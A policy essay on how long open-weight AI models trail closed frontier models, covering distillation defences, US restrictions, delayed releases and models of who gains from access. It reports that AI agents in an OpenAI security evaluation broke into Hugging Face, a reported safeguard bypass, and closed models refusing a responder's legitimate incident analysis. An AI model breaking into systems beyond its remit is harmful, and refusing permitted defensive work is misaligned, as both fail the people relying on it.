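Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new defences have cut the amount of data distillers collect by around 90 to 99 percent. The main defences restrict what newer accounts can do with Claude's reasoning and block requests that appear to be attempts to extract it. Accounts that keep trying face tighter limits and have to pay for the blocked requests. Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began.

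OpenAI reports similar progress. According to O'Shei, in the company's own tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra.

Distillers could lose 90% of their data without losing 90% of the benefit. If Alibaba's traffic fell by 90 to 99%, between 1.5 and 15 million exchanges would remain over a similar period. The higher figure is close to the total for all three campaigns that Anthropic reported in February. The comparison is rough because Anthropic measured the reasoning that distillers obtained, not the number of exchanges. But Anthropic's research found that student models improved significantly with fewer exchanges than the Chinese laboratories had collected.

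Developers can also keep using data they already have, or distil from another model. Anthropic acknowledges that its defences could achieve little if other companies don't adopt them. Developers can also distil from open-weight models, and nobody can cut off access to a copy that has been downloaded. Once one developer matches some ability of a closed model and publishes the weights, others can distil that ability from the published model.

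To defend against distillation, Anthropic has refused business worth a "meaningful" amount, covering trillions of tokens. Some customers have to update their software, and a few will be charged for harmless requests that Anthropic blocked by mistake, although it puts the error rate below 0.1%. O'Shei raises a more serious objection to hiding a model's reasoning. Customers use that reasoning to notice when an agent is going wrong, and with less of it to read, they may notice too late to prevent damage.

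### How much does distillation shorten the lag?

In July 2026, after American officials threatened investigations and sanctions over distillation, China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations against Chinese companies baseless, accused Washington of a double standard, and said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). In a note on its translation, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) observes that the ministry denies that Chinese companies have distilled American models while arguing that distillation is widespread in both countries. Lichtenberg (2026) describes a long-running debate about where standard practice ends and fraud begins.

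The ministry argues that Chinese models come out very soon after American ones. It doesn't explain why this matters, but a short interval leaves little time for copying. Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared on Moonshot's API 52 days after Claude Fable 5.1, which already had some of the new protections. Moonshot would have had to collect the data, train on it and test the result in that time, so it probably didn't get most of Kimi's ability from Fable 5.1.

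However, Moonshot could have learned from older models. According to Anthropic, Moonshot had over 23 million exchanges with Claude from May to July. A laboratory can use such data to bring its model close to where the frontier was a few months earlier, then close the remaining gap with its own reinforcement learning. Distillation could therefore have contributed a lot even though the lag is short, but the short lag does show that Chinese developers are not merely copying.

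No one seems to have published a good estimate of that contribution, measured in months. Anthropic's comparison of 80.4% with 71.8% doesn't provide one, because both student models had learned from Claude. A proper test would involve training the same model with and without a competitor's outputs, then comparing the release dates of the closed models that each version matched. Only the Chinese laboratories could do this for their own models, and they have no reason to publish the result.

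The compute formula gives a very loose upper limit on how much distillation helps. If a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute should trail by seven to ten months, then factors other than compute shortened the lag by five to eight months for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, but by no more than two for DeepSeek's V4 Pro. Those factors include published research, talented staff and luck with benchmarks as well as distillation. Nobody knows how large distillation's share is, which makes it harder to judge proposals to blacklist Chinese laboratories for distilling.

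The new defences may provide some evidence in 2027 of how much distillation matters. If it matters a great deal, open-weight models whose developers gathered their data after October 2026 should fall further behind, especially in coding and agentic work, which the alleged campaigns targeted most. The remote access rule will start to take effect at about the same time, so it will be hard to separate its effects from those of the defences.

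## Restricting, promoting and delaying models within the United States

Chip limits and distillation defences mainly affect developers abroad. At home, the US government can discourage companies from using Chinese models, help American developers publish rival ones, and influence when closed models go on sale. It did all three to some extent in 2026. Discouraging the use of Chinese models barely changes the open-weight lag. Delaying closed models shortens the public lag, but new American open models shorten it only if they beat the best Chinese ones.

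### Restricting the use of Chinese models

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. Four days later, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) described four measures against Chinese models that officials had considered in 2025:

- The Commerce Department could add several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, a blacklist of foreign parties that companies may not supply with American technology without a licence.
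- The National Security Agency (NSA) and the White House's cyber office could publish a warning about the laboratories, to put American companies off their models.
- The president could order that companies may host Chinese models only if they guarantee security and accept liability for breaches.
- The Commerce Department could restrict the models under its powers to protect domestic supply chains.

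Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation blocked all four ideas. By July 2026 some of those officials had left, and Kimi K3 had revived interest in the ideas. One of Axios's sources expected a slower approach than a ban, using procurement rules, threats of blacklisting and public pressure on companies that use the models.

The Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove those they had, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). The order is dated July 24, but the department published it only on October 20. It also covers other companies' products built with DeepSeek's technology. Agencies can ask for exceptions, and the order does not cover national security systems or models from Moonshot, Alibaba or Z.ai. The Star's *Washington’s DeepSeek ban may deter US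 firms from adopting Chinese AI models* (2026) reports experts' view that the ban might also influence private software firms and cloud providers. A firm that sells the same program to agencies and private customers may well drop DeepSeek everywhere to avoid maintaining two versions.

*US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported that an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List but that the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. As of October 15, the government had not listed any open-weight developer over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). A listing might achieve less than its supporters hope, because it restricts what companies may send to a laboratory but not what they may download from it. Z.ai, for example, was already on the list when it published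 GLM-5.3.

In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a security warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), but it concerned the copying of American models, not the dangers of running Chinese ones. There is no sign that the White House has issued the liability order or that the Commerce Department has issued the supply-chain rules.

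On November 20, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published a joint report after a seven-month investigation that examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. The companies were using Chinese open-weight models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). The committees compared the models to Huawei telecoms equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and which Congress later spent $5 billion to replace.

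The committees also wrote that it is no longer safe to assume Chinese models are six months behind in hacking. They cited an American developer's finding that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, a model five months older. AISI had already measured a lag of four to seven months in July, so the finding suggests less of a change than the committees' statement implies.

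### Why these rules bind companies first

Suppose a hospital software firm and a criminal group have both downloaded Kimi K3, and the US government then bans its use. The firm would probably switch to another model within months, because its auditors, insurers and customers ask which models it runs, and it would lose contracts if it broke the law. The criminal group, which was already breaking the law, could keep running its copy on a server rented under a false name.

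Officials also have no list of who holds the model weights. Uko (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, notes that downloadable weights could make an outright ban nearly impossible to enforce. Even companies may not know which models they are running because, according to the House Homeland Security Committee, people adapt and rename models and build them into other products without disclosing their origin. An American ban on business use also would not have stopped the attacker who, according to the committee, targeted several large South Korean financial institutions in September and October, reportedly with a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

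Restricting the use of a Chinese model does not change when its weights are released. It could slow the next Chinese model by reducing its developer's revenue, but a company that downloads the weights for free, or rents access from an American host, often pays the developer nothing. This may change, since some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

Liability for hosts could increase the number of unmonitored users. A host that runs Kimi K3 for its customers can log requests and ban people, much as the provider of a closed model can. If American hosts dropped the model for fear of lawsuits, some customers would move to American models, but others would download the weights and run them where no host could monitor their use.

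Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes testing all models for risks from hacking, biological weapons and loss of human control, instead of banning Chinese ones. Access to the American market would depend on the results. The same rules would apply to Kimi K3 and a closed American model, and a Chinese developer that wanted American customers might make its models safer in order to pass. However, a developer that failed or ignored the tests could still post its weights abroad.

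### Promoting American open models

Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported in late July that Trump administration officials were accusing the Chinese company Moonshot of copying an Anthropic model while defending open-weight models in general. The White House had already supported open models in *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025. The plan let developers decide whether to release weights, but called for the government to create a supportive environment for those that do. It recommended easier access to computing power for start-ups and academics, and a federal effort to help small businesses adopt open models. The White House argued that such models could become global standards and so had strategic value.

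A year later, more than 200 companies and other organisations signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated July 24. Amazon, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed it, but Anthropic did not. The signatories want the government to give start-ups and researchers more computing power, to invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They concede that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them. But they argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable ability, and that many outside researchers will find flaws that one company would miss.

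In September, Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, from October 2026, proposes that any laboratory claiming protection from antitrust law should have to publish capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule, after each has passed an independent risk evaluation. The leading closed laboratories want this protection so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation. The think tank argues that businesses choose Qwen or DeepSeek partly because American open releases are too irregular to plan around.

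The argument for promotion is most convincing for ordinary businesses. Many of them will use open-weight models whatever the government advises, because the models are cheap and adaptable, and the House Homeland Security Committee found that no American alternative competes on price and performance. A good American model would meet the demand that a ban would leave unmet. The Manhattan Institute cites independent tests in which Chinese models were far easier to trick or hijack than American ones, and several wrote less secure code for some users than for others. A bank that switched to a better-tested American model would be safer, and it would not lose its supplier if China restricted exports.

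These benefits mostly go to the people who run the safer model. A criminal group can strip the refusals from an American model as easily as from a Chinese one, and it will choose whichever works best. What matters to that group is the first date on which anyone publishes weights that match a given closed model:

W = min(W₁, W₂, …, Wₙ)

The lag between frontier and open-weight models depends on the first developer to match a frontier model with open weights, so an additional developer can shorten the lag but can't lengthen it. Amazon's Ergo, which was 175 days behind at release, didn't change the lag because better Chinese weights were already available. If an American company had released open weights matching Claude Fable 5.1 in 40 days, the lag would have been 40 days instead of the 64 that Kimi K3.1 Pro took.

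Promoting American open models could avoid shortening the lag if they stayed level with the Chinese ones or just behind. That seems hard to arrange, because a model far enough behind to be harmless will displace few competitors, and companies competing for the same users will try to overtake each other. The Manhattan Institute's bargain has this problem too. If American companies released weights a year after the closed model, their releases would not advance the open frontier, but few developers would choose them over a Chinese model two to four months behind the best closed models.

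The lag between frontier and open-weight models could grow if American models took so many users that Chinese companies stopped publishing their own. The lag would then depend on American releases, and American evaluators could delay a dangerous one. But according to the House committees, state funds and subsidised computing power are helping the leading Chinese developers sustain heavy losses, so competition is unlikely to drive them out soon.

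### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The government's most forceful interventions of 2026 affected American closed models. In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of June 2, President Trump told agencies to design a voluntary review of new models. The NSA's director would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models were advanced enough to qualify. Developers could give the government access to a qualifying model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom they could choose together with officials. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a draft from May had allowed up to 90 days, and some people in the industry had wanted 14.

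Agencies had 60 days to design the review. Ten days in, the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic separately, through the licensing directive mentioned earlier. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the directive arrived on June 12 and barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

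The government has not published its reasons. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites reports that an American company had told senior officials about a way to bypass the models' safeguards that would let users find unknown software flaws and write exploits. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it saw had found only a few minor, already known flaws, and that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could do the same. It warned that applying the same standard across the industry would stop almost all new releases.

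The Commerce Department relied on two powers, according to Mayer Brown. It can impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and it can privately tell a company that it needs a licence where there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence. The department had never before treated access to a model as an export, and doing so contradicted its advice on remote software from 2009, 2011 and 2014. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it may not have had that power already. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

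Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department regularly sends chip exporters private letters of this kind about particular Chinese buyers, but that a letter covering every foreigner was unprecedented.

On June 26 the department sent a second letter, which let selected partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5. The department ended the directive on June 30 (Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*). Anthropic announced in a post quoted by Willison (2026) that it would begin restoring access the next day. Fable 5 had been unavailable for 19 days.

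### The staggered release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI's case was less coercive, at least formally. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked the company to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. This was the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), published on June 26, confirmed that the company was starting with a small group of trusted partners at the government's request and had told officials who they were. OpenAI called the arrangement a short-term step that should not become the default, because it kept the best tools from cyber defenders and other users.

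OpenAI made the model generally available on July 9 (Holmberg, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, 2026), so most customers waited 13 days. A White House official denied that the government had cleared the model, saying OpenAI needed no permission (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026). That is legally correct, but the government had just forced a competitor to take two models off the market, and OpenAI may have doubted that it could safely refuse.

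### What the delays do to the gap

Delaying a closed model's launch by a day widens the gap between the internal and public frontiers by a day and shortens the public lag by a day, unless open-weight developers also have to wait. The table applies different delays to Claude Fable 5.1, the closed model that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched, assuming that Moonshot would still have released Kimi's weights on November 4.

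| Delay to Fable 5.1 | Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag at release |
|---|---|
| None | 64 days |
| 13 days, as with GPT-5.6 | 51 days |
| 30 days, the limit in the June order | 34 days |
| 90 days, the limit in the May draft | −26 days |

In the last row, anyone could have downloaded an open-weight model of this level 26 days before customers could use the closed one. The real effect of a 30-day review could be smaller, because the government can test a model while the developer is still testing it. It could also be larger, because the 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, and the general public might wait longer.

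On June 26 the government allowed American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure to receive Mythos 5, which let them look for flaws in their own systems before most people had the model. A short delay with a well-chosen group of partners could leave society better prepared even though the public lag is shorter. A suspension like Fable 5's is harder to defend on these grounds, because for 19 days it took the model away from defenders who were already using it. The suspension may also have slowed Anthropic's own research until June 26, since the company's foreign employees lost access.

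The voluntary review framework that the government completed in August leaves out open models. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser, told Axios that this could boost Chinese open-source companies (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026).

### Do closed laboratories want to eliminate their competition?

In July, David Sacks, an outside AI adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to "eliminate their open-source competition". Economists call it regulatory capture when companies shape regulation to serve their own interests. The laboratories have a motive to do so. Lawfare observes that a capable, freely available model undermines their business, and that a ban on Kimi K3 would send some of its American users back to OpenAI and Anthropic. One source told Axios that leading laboratories or their allies approach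 the administration every three to five months with an idea for banning open-source models.

That is the most specific evidence for the charge, and it comes from a single anonymous source who did not distinguish the laboratories from their allies. There is also public evidence against the charge. OpenAI has published weights and signed the July letter, although it had little to lose by signing because its open-weight models are well behind its closed ones. Anthropic did not sign the letter, which is consistent with the charge but doesn't prove it. In its June statement, the company supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent legal process, and that power would apply to Anthropic too. Such rules might still favour large companies, which can more easily afford to comply.

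Judging by these policies, the industry does not appear to control its regulator. Officials blocked all four measures against Chinese models in 2025, left open models out of the August framework, and took two of Anthropic's products off the market. Kyle Chan of Brookings told Axios that the administration seemed more afraid of "a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition. The laboratories' opponents also have commercial interests. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open-weight models, and Amazon and Microsoft rent servers to them. DoorDash, which also signed the letter, was one of the three companies that the House committees investigated for using Chinese models.

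A rule can be justified even if a company profits from it. AISI and CAISI, which sell no models, have also found in their tests that open-weight models are becoming good at hacking. The charge of regulatory capture is strongest against bans on business use, because these would bring closed laboratories new customers without taking the models away from criminal groups. It is weaker against a release test that applies equally to every developer, including Anthropic and OpenAI.

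## Whom a longer delay holds back

When a developer keeps a model's weights private, or a government makes it delay their release, some of the people who wanted the weights get the same capability another way. A delay holds back only those who don't. Commey sorts the people affected into three groups.

Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminal groups, have the most options. They can steal the weights, distil the closed model, buy access to it through intermediaries or use a comparable foreign model. Opportunistic attackers will misuse a model that is easy to get but won't go to much trouble for one. Like them, careless users, who cause harm by accident, take whatever is at hand. Defenders include hospital IT departments, security researchers and the volunteers who maintain open-source programs. Many of them have little money, and they can't break the law to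 get a model.

Zhang describes attackers by their organisation and infrastructure as well as their skill, and all three affect which group an attacker belongs to. A lone expert with no infrastructure may have no better access to a withheld model than a beginner.

### Commey's model step by step

Commey assumes that a group finds an adequate substitute at a random time, with a constant rate λ. The chance that it has found one after *t* years is

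1 − e^(−λt)

and the average wait is 1/λ years. If a group has several independent routes to a substitute, their rates add up. A criminal group that would succeed in stealing weights at a rate of 0.3 a year, and in buying secret access at a rate of 0.5, has a total rate of 0.8 and an average wait of 15 months.

If the developer publishes the weights instead, everyone has the model at once. This makes no difference after *t* years to somebody who would have found a substitute by then, so the capability that release adds for a group is

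q × e^(−λt)

where *q* is how useful the model is to that group. Commey's baseline rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which give average waits of about 13 and 17 months. The table sets *q* to 1 for everyone and assumes that opportunistic users never find a substitute.

| Time after release | Added for adversaries | Added for defenders | Added for users with no substitute |
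|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.79 | 0.84 | 1 |
| 1 year | 0.39 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 2 years | 0.15 | 0.25 | 1 |

Withholding the weights gives adversaries an advantage in access whenever their rate is higher than the defenders'. Commey measures the advantage in years of access, discounted so that later years count for less:

discounted access = λ / (ρ × (λ + ρ))

With the paper's discount rate ρ of 0.35, adversaries get 2.09 discounted years and defenders 1.90. The difference is equivalent to about two months.

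This doesn't settle whether to publish, because opportunistic users gain the most from release. Suppose a unit of capability does as much good in defenders' hands as it does harm in adversaries' hands. After one year, the good from release would exceed the harm by 0.50 − 0.39 = 0.11. Opportunistic users would cancel that advantage if a unit of capability did only a ninth as much harm in their hands as in adversaries' hands, even without counting the harm from being unable to recall the weights.

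The advantage to defenders is also fragile. In Commey's baseline, the model is slightly more useful to adversaries (1.10) than to defenders (0.95). Release adds more for defenders than for adversaries after a year (0.47 versus 0.43), but it adds more for adversaries for roughly the first seven months. Most published estimates of the open-weight lag are about seven months or shorter.

### Where the rates come from

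Commey assumed the rates for illustration. Nobody has measured how long sophisticated attackers or ordinary defenders need to find a substitute, and different rates can easily reverse the result. In one of Commey's examples, the rate is 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, so after a year, release adds 0.82 for adversaries and 0.22 for defenders.

That example may be closer to the truth for a closed model on general sale, because most security teams can subscribe. But a subscription isn't always enough. In July 2026, AI agents from an OpenAI security evaluation broke into the download site Hugging Face. According to Commey, the site's response team wanted AI help with more than 17,000 recorded attacker events. The team first tried closed models through commercial APIs, but the models refused the requests because they contained real attack commands and exploit code. The team finished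 the work on its own copy of GLM-5.2, which also let it keep the evidence on its own machines.

In this case the uncontrolled user was a defender, and closed models' safeguards hindered the work. This is one incident, and no one has published how often such refusals happen or how quickly a provider would lift them for a known responder. Hugging Face itself recommended leaving the safeguards on hosted models in place and keeping one's own vetted model in reserve.

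The assumption that each group finds its substitute independently may be a bigger problem than the rates themselves. The most likely substitute for a withheld model is now another developer's open weights, which everyone can download on the same day. At the baseline rates, an adversary has only a 21% chance of having a substitute after three months, and a defender has a 16% chance. But Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out 64 days after the first closed model of its level, so by then any of the three groups that could run it had a substitute. Commey acknowledges that the paper's model excludes shared events like this.

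If a rule stopped all the leading open-weight developers, however, the groups would gain access at different times, as they do in Commey's formulas. States could steal a model or train their own while opportunistic users and small defenders waited. The rules that would most delay opportunistic users would therefore also leave small defenders furthest behind sophisticated attackers.

### Four release policies

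Commey compares four policies by adding up the benefits of access, the harm from each group and the drawbacks of irreversible release. Each policy comes out best under some of the 2,048 combinations of assumptions that Commey tests.

| Policy | When it tends to be best | Share of combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Closed access only | Misuse is severe and adversaries are slow to find substitutes | 18.3% |
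| Selected defenders first, then open weights | Misuse is fairly high, but wide access would help defenders | 31.3% |
| Open weights with safeguards, at once | Misuse is moderate | 43.6% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions, at once | There is very little misuse | 6.8% |

The percentages depend on which ranges Commey chose to test, so they are not probabilities. The share for closed access rises from 7.7% with narrower ranges to 32.3% with wider ones. Changing the assumed benefits of open access affects the ranking at least as much as changing how fast adversaries find substitutes. Someone who already favours open or closed models could choose plausible numbers to support that preference, so the model is more useful for finding out what people disagree about than for choosing a policy.

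Safeguards do well in these results even though Commey assumes that sophisticated attackers can remove them. At baseline, they deter 62% of opportunistic misuse and reduce defenders' effectiveness by 13%. But they can deter misuse only if the developer builds ones that work. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that in the British and American government tests, Kimi K3 helped with exploits and offensive operations without resistance. For a model like that, an open release with safeguards would hardly differ from one without them.

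### Giving defenders the model first

A defender-first window gives selected defenders, such as browser makers and power companies, a head start over attackers. But having the model protects nobody until the defenders have found the flaws, written fixes and installed them. Commey's condition for a useful window is

deployment time < the earlier of adversary's substitute and public release

If defenders finish at a rate μ, adversaries find a substitute at a rate λ and the window lasts τ years, the chance of meeting the condition is

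μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

The table below uses Commey's baseline rate of 0.95 for adversaries. The middle column uses the baseline rate for selected defenders, 2.5 a year, so they take about five months on average. The last column shows defenders who take two years.

| Length of window | Chance of success if defenders average 5 months | Chance if they average 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 18% | 4% |
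| 64 days | 33% | 8% |
| 6 months | 60% | 18% |
| 1 year | 70% | 26% |
| No limit | 72% | 34% |

Even an unlimited window often fails, because an adversary may find a substitute first. Making defenders faster therefore helps more than extending an already long window. Extending the window from six months to a year raises the faster defenders' chance of success by ten percentage points, while a slow group that became as fast as them would gain 42 points with the window still at six months.

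A closed model on general sale similarly gives defenders time, which ends when somebody publishes the weights of an equally good model. For Claude Fable 5.1, that happened after 64 days.

Commey recommends ending a window when defenders reach milestones rather than on a fixed date. Examples include tested patches and coverage of important open-source components. This seems right for a developer that controls its own release. But the developer can't stop a rival from publishing first, so it would still have to plan for an unknown deadline.

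It also matters who gets early access. Commey's baseline assumption is that selected defenders have about half the reach of defenders under an open release. Anthropic and the US government can easily think of the largest software companies and utilities, but they are less likely to think of a volunteer who maintains a component that thousands of hospitals use. An early copy may also be of little use to a volunteer with no time or hardware. A wider group would cover more of these people, but each additional recipient could leak the model.

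### Delay as time to adapt

In a 2025 essay, *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner argues for a limited delay. She calls the gap between frontier models and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer", a period when people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

Toner distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed capability. A government that wants to know who is building the most advanced models can watch the few companies with enormous computing clusters. Stopping terrorists from getting AI help with smallpox is much harder, because the compute needed for that capability keeps falling. Toner compares this to the amount of uranium needed for a bomb shrinking every year. Inspectors would start by watching enrichment plants, but would eventually have to watch anyone with a large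 plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

She therefore rejects indefinite non-proliferation, meaning an attempt to keep dangerous AI capabilities permanently in a few hands. She does support delaying open releases by a limited time. The buffer can also grow at the other end, if people learn earlier that a capability is coming. If *F* is the date when experts can clearly forecast it, and *W* is again the date of the matching open-weight release, then

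adaptation buffer = W − F

Regulating open weights moves *W* later but restricts people's access, while better testing and forecasting move *F* earlier without restricting anyone. In 2025, Toner thought society had already entered the buffer for models that help novices make known pathogens, because companies' own tests were a clear enough warning.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes what people could do with the extra time. It sorts measures by where they interrupt the path from an AI capability to the harm it causes. If the threat is an AI-assisted attack on a power grid, governments can cooperate to catch and prosecute attackers, which makes an attempt riskier for them. Grid operators can use AI to find and fix flaws so that an attempt fails. Hospitals can install backup power so that a successful attack kills fewer people.

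Some of these measures don't involve AI and would also help against attackers who use stolen models or no model at all. Bernardi and colleagues want the measures to complement restrictions, which they expect to become less practical as more developers can train advanced models. They cite 56 models, from 29 organisations, that had already used more compute than GPT-3. They also recommend releasing frontier systems in stages to give society more time, and using frontier models for defence while they are ahead of widely available ones.

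### The case for resilience over non-proliferation

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more sceptical of restrictions. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that non-proliferation is infeasible, since many organisations know how to build capable models and malicious actors can ignore licences. They also consider it brittle, because if everyone relies on keeping a capability secret, one leak or one cheaper training method removes the protection. If a few companies supply all the models, attackers can exploit the same weakness everywhere, as worms did in Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

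Narayanan and Kapoor would put the effort into resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. Their examples include early warning systems, incentives for software developers to use AI defensively, and legal protection for researchers who look for flaws. Unlike Toner, they count open model releases among the measures that can increase resilience. They concede that such releases might make a superintelligent AI harder to control, so they advise policymakers to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course.

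They returned to the subject in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026). There they worry mainly that restrictions would escalate. A government determined to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading would have to restrict open weights, then API access, and perhaps the movement of researchers. They compare this to American restrictions on encryption software. The government imposed export controls and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer for releasing such software. It later rolled the restrictions back, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

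Kapoor and Narayanan's other precedent is hacking. For years, anyone has been able to download programs that find software flaws on a scale no human could match. Defenders adopted these programs too, and had an advantage because they had better access to the systems they were testing. Kapoor and Narayanan take this as evidence that society can absorb a large jump in attackers' abilities without extraordinary restrictions.

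This precedent is only partly reassuring. As they acknowledge, teenagers could take down leading websites in the early years of the internet, and schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended now. Zhang adds that an attacker needs to succeed only once while a defender has to guard every route, and cites early polling in which experts leaned towards attackers having the advantage, at least in the short term. AI agents can also increasingly write and carry out whole attacks by themselves, which the older tools didn't do.

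### What the two sides share

Both camps expect dangerous capabilities to spread eventually, and both think a delay is useful if defenders use it. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access might help in the short run and that testing before release could give defenders time. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) write that slowing the pace of change "can buy valuable time", but they expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They call resilience the most neglected defence. Toner warns that even a well-used delay may be too short if several threats arrive at once.

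Toner disagrees with Kapoor and Narayanan about how much restriction those extra months justify. Toner would accept some friction for every dangerous capability. Kapoor and Narayanan ask anyone proposing restrictions to specify in advance where they would stop, because each new model will give them a new reason to go further. An expiry date would meet part of this objection. If a law held back a model for ninety days and no longer, defenders would know how long they had, and officials could not quietly turn the delay into a ban.

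Kapoor and Narayanan admit that resilience, the critics' alternative to non-proliferation, has its own difficulty. It needs legislators, agencies, hospitals, schools and small firms to act, many of them without money or staff for it, while non-proliferation needs action from one government and a few companies. If these groups won't act within three months, they may not act within six either, in which case a longer delay would mostly postpone the harm.

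### How long defences take

There is little evidence on how quickly people turn access to a strong model into working protection, and Commey lists that speed among the quantities nobody has measured. In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that collects software flaws found with AI and passes them to the people who can fix them. According to Commey, the announcement gave no figures for how long the fixes took.

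One reason protection arrives late is that published fixes take time to reach users' computers. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, call this interval the patch gap. GLM-5.3 used Mozilla's published fixes to build Firefox exploits that let an attacker read a user's files and steal saved passwords once the user loaded a malicious page.

Security specialists already knew about the patch gap. Mythos Preview had demonstrated its leap in hacking ability in April, and Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, so defenders had about four months' warning that models would get better at hacking. The gap was still open when Ament and colleagues ran their experiments. Mozilla is also better placed than most defenders, because it controls the program and can send updates directly to users. A hospital with an old scanner has to wait for the manufacturer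 to issue a patch, and may have to take the scanner out of service to install it.

By the end of October, the strain was visible well beyond browsers. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of critical flaws that people were calling "Black October". Lambert, a researcher who follows open models closely, thought more people and money were going into repairs, and he took reports of overstretched emergency responders as a sign that the system was working. But he expected the number of newly discovered flaws to take a long time to level off.

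Habits and institutions change more slowly still. Bernardi and colleagues point out that measures against smoking took decades to introduce after its dangers were widely known. Screening DNA orders or rebuilding a hospital network should not take that long, but it could easily take longer than the current lag. Raschka puts that lag at 93 days in general, and Barry puts it at six to seven months for hacking.

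A simple calculation shows what a longer lag would be worth. If defenders start work when a closed model first has a capability and need *D* months, and an open-weight model follows after *L* months, they are exposed to uncontrolled users for

D − L months, or not at all if L is larger than D

| Time needed for the defence | Exposed with a 3-month lag | Exposed with a 6-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 0 months | 0 months |
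| 5 months | 2 months | 0 months |
| 2 years | 21 months | 18 months |

The extra three months don't help defenders who would have finished in time anyway. They matter most for defenders who need between three and six months, because they now finish in time. The slowest group is exposed for three months less, which helps, but it is still exposed for a year and a half. If defenders start only after the first attack with an open-weight model, the longer lag postpones the attack but doesn't shorten their exposure.

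### What uncontrolled users could still run

A longer delay would keep uncontrolled users from getting the next model, but not from using the models they already have. Usefulness in Commey's formula should therefore measure only how much the next model improves on those existing copies, much as a test of marginal risk would.

Models that are already widely available may also become more dangerous. Toner warns that new techniques could suddenly make them much better at hacking. Someone who finds a better way to train or direct a model can apply it to weights that have already been released, and delaying new releases would not prevent this.

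Even without any law, hardware costs keep some people from running large open-weight models. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models, for Kimi K3. At an assumed rental price of $3 per chip per hour, that is $192 an hour, or about $4,600 a day. An organised criminal group could afford this for long enough to carry out an attack, but a teenager probably couldn't, nor could many small defenders.

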